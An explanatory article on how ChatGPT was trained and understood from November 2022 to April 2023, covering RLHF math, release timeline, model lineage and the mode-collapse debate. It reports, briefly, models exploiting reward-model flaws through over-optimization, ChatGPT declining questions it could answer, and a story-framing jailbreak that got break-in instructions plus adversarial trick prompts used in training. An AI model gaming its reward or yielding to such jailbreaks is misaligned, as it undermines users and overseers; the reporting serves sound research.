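# How ChatGPT's training, prompts and use of user conversations were understood in its first months (November 2022 to April 2023)

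## What was ChatGPT when it was released, and what could outsiders see of it?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, which released it on a public website on 30 November 2022. Visitors typed a question or request, the program wrote an answer, and they could reply to continue the conversation. It ran on a language model, a kind of software that OpenAI had been selling access to since 2020.

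OpenAI described ChatGPT in a blog post and published no technical paper about it. Outsiders had to piece together how the company had trained the model, what text the model received, and what happened to users' conversations.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It works in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, a model might handle "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able". Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT and Whisper APIs now permits integration into apps* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that a thousand tokens make roughly 750 English words. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and most of the probability goes to "Paris". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page-long answer takes several hundred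 rounds.

The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts writing, including any text the user does not see. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens. That is about 1,500 words, so most of a 5,000-word essay would not have fit.

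Models get their abilities from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model on a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on enough sentences about cats, the model gives "mat" a higher probability than "treaty" as the next word after "the cat sat on the". GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as thousands of English sentences paired with their French translations.

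Unlike a prompt, both stages of training change the model's weights. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may follow the correction for as long as it stays in the prompt, but the weights don't change. Anyone who claims that ChatGPT "learned" something from a user has to specify whether the weights changed or the information was only in the prompt.

### From continuing a text to answering a message

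A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. People therefore used GPT-3 by writing the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted, often including worked examples. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window. Examples raised GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

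One of their tests was correcting English grammar. A prompt in their format looks like this (the first pair of sentences is invented here, the third line is theirs):

```
Poor English input: She don't like the rain.
Good English output: She doesn't like the rain.
Poor English input: The patient was died.
Good English output:
```

GPT-3 filled in "The patient died." Nothing in the prompt asks for a correction; the pattern does all the work. With ChatGPT, the same request could be an ordinary message:

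> Can you fix the grammar in this sentence? The patient was died.

The chat format also made mistakes easier to fix. When GPT-3 corrected a clumsy sentence about renting a house cheap in St. Louis, it dropped the word "cheap", which changed the meaning. A ChatGPT user could reply that the price mattered, instead of having to rework the prompt and run it again as in the completion format.

GPT-3 often failed to follow a bare request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this partly to the model's training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with more requests of the same sort, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable continuation, since a line like that could easily come from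 a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, called next-word prediction "very different than safely and effectively doing a task" in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a set of models that it had fine-tuned from GPT-3 with the help of human demonstrations and rankings. The people who judged the outputs preferred InstructGPT's even when OpenAI added a prefix to GPT-3's prompt to coax it into following instructions, so clever prompting had not closed the gap. The fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and OpenAI thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. (The company gave no such figure for ChatGPT in its launch post.)

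In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API, the paid interface through which developers send text to its models from their own programs. Plain requests had therefore worked for developers for at least ten months before ChatGPT came out, and much of what struck the public as new in December 2022 was already available to developers. ChatGPT added training on dialogue and a free website that required no programming.

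ChatGPT still worked by predicting text, even though users saw a chat box. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to developers in March 2023, it explained in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that developers would now send a series of messages, which the system still turned into a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

### The release

OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT free to use during a "research preview", which it said was meant to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. The short launch post introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, summarised its training in two paragraphs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, on top of a model from the "GPT-3.5 series"), listed known faults and showed sample conversations. In one, a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answers as if the visit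 had happened and says Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then answers as if the visit were imaginary. OpenAI chose the sample, so it is better evidence of how the company wanted ChatGPT to respond than of how often it did so.

Users could flag bad answers on the site, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in API credits. According to later reporting quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president said ChatGPT reached one million users within five days.

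OpenAI gave outsiders few ways to study ChatGPT. It published no paper on the system. The closest substitute was the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes the training method as OpenAI had applied it to an older model. OpenAI also did not publish the weights, so nobody outside the company could run the model on their own machines or examine its internals. ChatGPT had no API at first. Until March 2023 it was mainly available through its graphical interface, as SiliconANGLE noted in *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023), and outsiders tested it largely by typing prompts into the chat box.

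### Timeline to the end of April 2023

Where an entry names no other source, it follows OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company's running log of changes.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- 15 December 2022: OpenAI made the model less likely to refuse questions, began rolling out saved conversations, and tried a daily message cap on some users.
- 9 January 2023: OpenAI updated the model again and added a button to stop an answer midway.
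- 30 January 2023: OpenAI announced better factuality and mathematics.
- 1 February 2023: In *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month, which it extended beyond the United States on 10 February.
- 9 February 2023: OpenAI began to let subscribers choose between the standard model and a faster one, "Turbo".
- 13 February 2023: OpenAI made the faster model the default for subscribers and changed the free model so as to serve more people.
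- 1 March 2023: OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT's model, as Kahn reported that day in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* (2023).
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI gave subscribers access to GPT-4, a newer and more capable model.
- 20 March 2023: A software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the site offline, as it recounted in OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.
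- 23 March 2023: OpenAI announced plugins, including an experimental one for browsing the web, and began admitting people from a waitlist.
- 31 March 2023: Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary limit on ChatGPT's processing of Italian residents' data, according to WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023).
- 12 April 2023: The Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April.
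- 25 April 2023: OpenAI let users switch off their chat history and so keep new conversations out of training, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023). OpenAI's own log has the change under 3 May.
- 28 April 2023: OpenAI restored the service in Italy, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

People who compared notes on ChatGPT during these months had often used different models. OpenAI logged four changes to the website's model between mid-December and mid-February, before GPT-4 arrived. It mostly said very little about them, and the entry for 30 January is a single sentence. From 15 December, the bottom of the screen showed a version label with a date. Transcripts that include this label are much more useful because they show which version was used.

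According to OpenAI, the March fault was in the website and did not involve the model, although it is easy to mistake for the model repeating other people's chats. The website kept user information in a temporary store on its servers. When someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the data could stay in a shared connection and be returned to the next person who made a request. The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

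### What outsiders had to work with

Outsiders' evidence about ChatGPT came from OpenAI's statements, its developer documentation, the traffic between browser and server, the model's answers, press reports and policy pages.

OpenAI's public statements show what the company was willing to claim about matters only it could observe, such as the training. The statements were brief, and nobody outside could check them. OpenAI has also made small changes to them since. The launch post now directs readers to chatgpt.com, although the site ran at chat.openai.com in early 2023, and in April 2024 OpenAI replaced the name "ChatGPT API" in its March 2023 announcement.

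The developer documentation, written for paying programmers, can show which models OpenAI offered, what it called them and what format of text they accepted. Before March 2023 it covered models related to ChatGPT, and readers had to work out how much of it applied to ChatGPT itself. This became less uncertain that month, when OpenAI stated in its API announcement that the model on offer, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the same one it used in ChatGPT.

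Anyone could use the tools built into an ordinary browser to see exactly what their computer sent to ChatGPT and what came back. *A Quick Look into ChatGPT's Network Traffic* (2023), by Keysight, which makes network-testing equipment, traced a session from login onwards. The browser requested a list of up to 20 earlier conversations and received a title, a creation date and an identifier for each. It then requested the available models and received names such as "text-davinci-002-render". These records are strong evidence of what passed over the connection, but only weak evidence of what happened on OpenAI's servers. The servers could add text to a message before the model received it, and no browser tool would have revealed that. The model names were also weak evidence of what the models were, since they were just labels chosen by an engineer.

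The model's answers were the most plentiful evidence, and they can show how it behaved with a given prompt. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the first days, reported that ChatGPT refused a blunt question about how to break into a house but explained it when a character in a story asked. The answers are weaker evidence about the system itself, because the way it described itself depended on the prompt. In *ChatGPT: First Impressions*, a user's collection of early transcripts, the program describes itself in one exchange as a language model unable to perceive the user's beliefs, and in another, where the user has cast it as an AI trying to talk its way out of a box, as "a self-aware and sentient being". OpenAI also warned that the model could claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight rewording, so a single screenshot is poor proof of what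 the model knew.

Press reports can supply dates and insiders' accounts, but the launch coverage had few such accounts. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, for example, described an "early demo" largely in the words of OpenAI's own post. Insiders' accounts came later, including the story of the betting pool and an explanation of the system by a former head of OpenAI's applied engineering group in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*.

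Finally, policy pages can show what OpenAI allowed itself to do with a conversation, but not whether it did so in a particular case. The scope of each promise also matters. In the March 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised not to train on data that customers sent through the API unless they opted in, but it made no such promise there about conversations on the website.

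## What did OpenAI say about how ChatGPT was trained?

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but with "slight differences in the data collection setup". The post's two paragraphs on training are mostly about those differences. The InstructGPT paper gives the equations and settings that the post leaves out.

The training had three stages. First, people wrote example conversations, and OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on them. Then people ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers would get higher scores from the reward model.

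### Writing the conversations

OpenAI had people it called AI trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. For example, a trainer might write a user's message saying that a basil plant is dying, then write the assistant's reply asking how often it gets water. OpenAI then trained the model on these conversations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning.

Trainers could consult suggestions written by a model while composing their replies. OpenAI did not say which model wrote them, or how often trainers used them nearly unchanged. Some of the "human" replies may therefore be lightly edited model output, which could have passed an older model's habits of phrasing on to ChatGPT.

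OpenAI then mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT dataset, which it had converted into dialogue. The post doesn't explain how, but presumably each instruction became a user's message and each answer the assistant's reply. The older data had little real conversation in it. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, only 8.4% of the customer prompts in its ranking data were chat, against 45.6% for generating text such as stories and advertisements. Some of the chat prompts were scripts in which the customer described a friendly AI assistant, typed a few lines labelled "Human" and "AI", and left the last one for the model to fill in.

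The trainers' conversations supplied something the InstructGPT data mostly lacked. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers. One of them, the scientist Liam Fedus, said the conversational data had turned out to have a big positive effect, but he gave no measurements.

### From rankings to a score

For the second stage, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot and picked one of the model's messages at random. It had the model generate several alternatives to that message, and trainers ranked them from best to worst. Because the choice was random, the rankings covered later replies in a conversation as well as opening ones.

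The launch post says only that trainers ranked "two or more" responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of a prediction for the next token. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

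$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and for InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged 0.

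Training adjusts the reward model's weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $E$ is an average over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler preferred A. If the labeler preferred B, which the model had given only a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The fraction in front stops a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with six pairs.

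The researchers also had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs and the model was in effect trained on it several times.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted which of two responses a labeler would prefer about as well as another labeler's choice did. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, the models matched the preferences of labelers whose choices they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, so they were wrong about more than a quarter of the pairs in both cases. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

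Training on rankings discards most of what people notice about an answer. InstructGPT's labelers also recorded whether each answer made things up, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction, but the loss uses only which answer they preferred. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of ChatGPT's main developers, discussed this on the podcast TalkRL in autumn 2022, shortly before the launch. He said that in an earlier project, raters might spend half an hour comparing two answers, but training used only one bit of information from each comparison. Adding their other ratings to the training had barely helped. Schulman called the finding frustrating and the method "kind of dumb", but hard to beat.

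### Optimizing against the score

For the last stage, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. In the InstructGPT version, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and another model estimates the expected score. PPO then changes the weights so that answers scoring above the estimate become more probable and those scoring below it become less probable. It limits how much each update can change the probabilities, because a large update based on a few hundred answers could easily ruin the model.

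InstructGPT's training maximised this quantity:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalizes the model in training for diverging from the fine-tuned copy, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

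To see how large the drift penalty is, suppose that the model in training writes a 100-token answer and gives each token 1.2 times the probability that the frozen copy would. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is $100 \times \ln 1.2$, or about 18.2. InstructGPT's researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02, which makes the penalty about 0.36. An answer that the reward model scores at 1.2 would then have a net reward of about 0.84.

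The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on answers much like those of the fine-tuned model, so its scores become less reliable as new answers differ more from them.

Without the pretraining term, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in text from GPT-3's pretraining, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. They also tried raising $\beta$ instead, which greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

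Applying this to ChatGPT only requires changing $x$ to the conversation so far and $y$ to the assistant's next message, though the post doesn't spell this out. The post mentions PPO but not the drift penalty or the pretraining term. Its phrase "the same methods" suggests that OpenAI used at least the drift penalty.

OpenAI wrote that it went through "several iterations of this process". Schulman explained on TalkRL that the process is repeated because, after some reinforcement learning, the model begins to exploit flaws in the reward model, whose scores are no longer accurate for the answers the model now writes. The developers then collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and ChatGPT's training may have relied more on repeating these steps.

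### InstructGPT's data and results

The InstructGPT paper gives the following numbers of training prompts. They describe InstructGPT in early 2022, and OpenAI gave no equivalent for ChatGPT.

| Stage | Written by labelers | From OpenAI's customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

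The first row overstates how much separate work the labelers did, because the researchers often built several training examples from one labeler's instruction. The second row understates the data, since each prompt came with a ranking of four to nine answers. Those rankings produce between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, minus any ties. The PPO prompts needed no human answers or rankings, because the reward model scored the outputs.

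The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI told users there, in a recurring notice, that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts and took at most 200 from any one user. Since OpenAI mixed the InstructGPT dataset into ChatGPT's, it very probably trained ChatGPT on these customers' text before releasing it.

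InstructGPT's main result was that labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's. They chose answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion weights, over those from GPT-3 at the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given the instruction-following prefix. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3.

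The judges had also supplied the training data, so the model might simply have learned their personal tastes. To test this, the researchers hired a second group that had produced none of the data, and it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The 85% figure measures preference rather than accuracy, which a separate check addressed more directly. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

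While producing InstructGPT's training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it mostly did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. ChatGPT refused many such requests. OpenAI may have used the same algorithm for both models, but it must have wanted different answers from the people who wrote and ranked them for ChatGPT.

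Staff later described this in slightly different ways. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences. In the same interview, Jan Leike listed what the raters were looking for, and a refusal message was on the list for tasks the model was not supposed to do. The two accounts fit together if "automatically" means that OpenAI built no separate refusal mechanism into the model. The raters still had to reward refusals. (The website also had a separate filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some unsafe content, so not every blocked message is evidence about the training.)

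### What the faults suggest about the data

OpenAI listed ChatGPT's known faults in the launch post and blamed several on the training. In some ways, the list is more informative about the training data than OpenAI's description of the method is.

The first fault was that ChatGPT wrote plausible answers that were wrong. One reason OpenAI gave was that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The reward model receives a prompt and an answer and returns a number, without checking whether the answer is true. If a trainer ranks a confident mistake above a vaguer but correct answer, the reward model learns to score confident mistakes highly.

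ChatGPT's trainers could not be expected to catch every mistake. On TalkRL, Schulman discussed WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web pages, which it cited. Its raters often knew nothing about the topic, and Schulman thought they would have found it very hard to judge the answers without the citations. ChatGPT could not browse the web at release, so its trainers had no such citations.

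OpenAI said that supervised fine-tuning has a different problem, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the trainer knows. For example, a trainer who grew up in a small town might write that its library opened in 1911. If the date was in the pretraining text and the model can recall it, the example teaches the model to give facts it knows. If not, the example teaches it to give a precise date when it doesn't know one. The trainer can't tell which is happening. For the same reason, trainers sometimes write "I don't know" in reply to questions that the model could have answered.

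OpenAI said that training ChatGPT to be more careful made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. The InstructGPT paper had already described a similar problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The paper suggested that this may have happened because labelers were told to reward humility about what one knows.

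Schulman thought the problem was solvable, at least up to a point. He said on the podcast that language models are well calibrated when they predict single tokens, meaning that about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence turn out right. So the model has information about its own uncertainty, and the difficulty is getting it to express that in whole sentences. He returned to the subject in a talk on 19 April 2023, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder summarised his approach as using imitation to teach patterns of behaviour and reinforcement learning to teach their limits, with the choice of a suitable reward model as one of the obstacles. This is compatible with the launch post, since reinforcement learning can teach a model when to hold back only if the reward depends on whether the answer is true.

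OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive". Before the launch, Schulman had said that he worried less about random disagreement between raters than about biases they share, such as a preference for long answers. Collecting more rankings averages out random disagreement but does not remove a shared bias. He added that raters can be instructed to reward brevity. OpenAI had told raters in InstructGPT's final evaluation to count overly long or rambling answers as unhelpful, but if ChatGPT's trainers had a similar instruction, it did not prevent ChatGPT from being too wordy.

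The model's habit of repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI seems to have come from the rankings too. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI had not explicitly put the phrase into the training and that human raters had ranked it highly. Agarwal agreed, a little tentatively, and said that the raters had begun to favour things they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you're not. If so, the phrase came from a preference of the raters that went beyond OpenAI's list of criteria.

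Training did not always produce the behavior the raters wanted. According to Leike, they wanted the model to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear. OpenAI conceded in the launch post that the model usually guessed instead, although the post's first sample conversation shows ChatGPT asking a programmer for more context.

On TalkRL, Schulman had also predicted ChatGPT's general tone. He said that reinforcement learning from human feedback narrows a model from all the styles on the internet to something like one style, which depends on the instructions given to raters. His example was a style that is safe, not too controversial and "a bit corporate".

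### Over-optimization

OpenAI also attributed the wordiness to "well-known over-optimization issues". Over-optimization happens when training pushes the reward model's score so high that answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent.

The effect is expensive to measure with real people, because someone has to judge the answers again at every step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which OpenAI cited in the launch post, replaced the people with a model. The researchers took InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion weights, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked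 its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula closely:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty above. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in InstructGPT's objective. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at a distance of about 4.5. At a distance of about 12, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, while the proxy score is still rising.

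Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. InstructGPT's researchers had added the drift penalty to limit over-optimization, but in these experiments it only made the model stop earlier. At any given distance from the start, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could be sensitive to their settings.

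This could have made ChatGPT wordy. If trainers somewhat prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and PPO then makes answers longer than those same trainers would choose. But the experiment did not involve ChatGPT. Its gold judge was a model whose judgments were always consistent, unlike people's, and its proxies stayed fixed during optimization, whereas OpenAI repeated the cycle for ChatGPT. The study supports the mechanism but does not show how much of ChatGPT's wordiness it explains.

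*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and Gao and colleagues' formula fits those too. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length is probably only one of the features that training can exploit. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied it without finding a clear law.

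*Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), the abstract of a conference talk, described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result. For ChatGPT, the trainers' rankings stood in for what users wanted, and the reward model stood in for the trainers. The trainers' preference for long answers is a problem with the first approximation, and over-optimization is a problem with the second.

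### What OpenAI left out

The launch post's two paragraphs on method contain no quantity more precise than "two or more" responses and "several" iterations. Among the things OpenAI did not disclose there are:

- the size of ChatGPT and of its reward models
- the number of trainers and the instructions they worked from
- the number of conversations and rankings, and the proportions in which OpenAI mixed new data with old
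- the number of rounds and the settings for PPO
- whether conversations with ChatGPT's users would play any part in later training.

OpenAI had published most of the equivalent details for InstructGPT earlier the same year, including the use of about 40 contractors, roughly 13,000 demonstrations and a reward model with 6 billion weights. These figures can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, because "the same methods" describes the procedure and gives no reason to expect the same quantities. Leike spoke only of "a large group of people" who compared responses.

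Over the following months, OpenAI staff gave some of the background but almost none of the numbers. Fedus told Heaven that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". The InstructGPT described in the paper started from GPT-3, so Fedus probably meant a later model of that name. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of its predecessors.

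Leike also said that all the preference data "got merged into one training run", which seems to conflict with the several iterations described in the launch post. OpenAI may have gathered data over several rounds and then used all of it to train the final model, but that is a guess.

People outside the company had used ChatGPT before the release. Schulman said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions for a few months, and Leike mentioned trusted users who gave feedback. In an account by The Verge (2024), Fedus recalled that about 10% of an early test group used the chatbot every day. The launch post does not mention these testers, so it is unclear whether any of their conversations were in the training data. On whether the model was ready, Schulman said that "limited evaluations" had shown it to be a bit more factual and safe than other models, but the post contains no results from these evaluations.

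The launch post describes only the first public version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI continued to train it after 30 November. By March 2023, according to Heaven, OpenAI was having one chatbot write prompts meant to trick another into breaking its rules, and adding the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. Agarwal said OpenAI also added tricks that users had discovered.

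## Which model and which texts was ChatGPT built on?

According to the launch post, OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from "a model in the GPT-3.5 series" that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI first made the name GPT-3.5 public around the time of the launch, in its "Model index for researchers", a documentation page that listed the models in its API and briefly described how it had trained each one.

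### The model index

Developers picked a model in the API by name. The original GPT-3 was "davinci", and later versions had names like text-davinci-002. Developers generally assumed text-davinci-002 was an improved GPT-3 until OpenAI disclosed in the index that it had built the model on code-davinci-002, which it had been offering for writing computer programs.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, drew up a family tree from the index. The main entries are:

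| Model | Built on | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | (the original GPT-3) | none |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | unclear | none named; its data mixes text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

The researchers connected GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed arrow, because OpenAI had not specified how the training of the two series differed.

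FeedME was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. If a labeler scores three answers to the same prompt 7, 5 and 2, FeedME trains the model to imitate the first and drops the other two, so the model never learns what was wrong with them. PPO, by contrast, can also make poor answers less probable.

OpenAI cautioned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so models in the table that were trained by the same method might have had different data. A difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 could therefore come from the data as easily as from PPO.

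### A mistake about text-davinci-002

The index also settled an argument that had started shortly before ChatGPT's release. In an essay titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", the pseudonymous researcher janus attributed mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mode collapse means that a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs where one would expect variety. For example, when janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97.

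But OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, which seems to date from before 23 November 2022, janus reported hearing this from several credible sources and apologised for spreading the error. The original post's observations still held, although its title gave the wrong explanation for them. The index then listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME, which confirmed the correction.

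janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. Looking back, janus suspected that silence from people who seemed likely to know had passed for confirmation.

OpenAI had made the mistake easy by using the name InstructGPT for models trained with two different methods. The InstructGPT paper gave the name to models produced by a procedure ending in PPO. In a January 2022 blog post, OpenAI announced that "these InstructGPT models" were the default in its API. A reader of both would conclude that the default models had gone through PPO, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) gave that impression. In a side note to the blog post, OpenAI did disclose that the API versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method",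 which it said it would describe in a later publication.

The correction didn't rule out RLHF as a cause of the 97s. FeedME trains a model on other models' top-rated answers, so if some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies. Asked where the top-rated answers came from, Jan Leike said "a mix of previously trained models" and added that few if any were from base models, meaning models with pretraining only. He did not say how OpenAI had trained the models in that mix.

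*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, tested this on text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. Across several prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more evenly than the fine-tuned models. The post suggested that the drift penalty in RLHF might be the reason, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has none.

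One commenter was unconvinced because text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept producing cheerful rhyming verse whatever they were asked for, while text-davinci-002 readily changed form. The commenter argued that measuring uncertainty over each next token could miss this kind of sameness. A model might have many ways to word each line of a story and still end every story with a wedding. The random-number test does measure something narrower than what users were complaining about. Even specialists were still confusing how the models were related months after OpenAI had published this information. The post had used davinci as the base model, and its author added the right comparison after other commenters pointed out that it should have used code-davinci-002.

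### A family tree from outside OpenAI

On 11 December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) released an essay in which they tried to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to a stage of training. They had started writing it three days earlier and kept revising it until May 2023. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), a copy from February, preserves some of the original wording next to the corrections.

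In their tree, GPT-3 has two lines of descendants. OpenAI trained one line on code, which produced the early Codex models, and the other on instructions, which produced text-davinci-001. The lines meet in code-davinci-002, and the tree then branches into text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, with ChatGPT as a sibling of text-davinci-003. They took the descent of the text-davinci models from OpenAI's index and inferred much of the rest.

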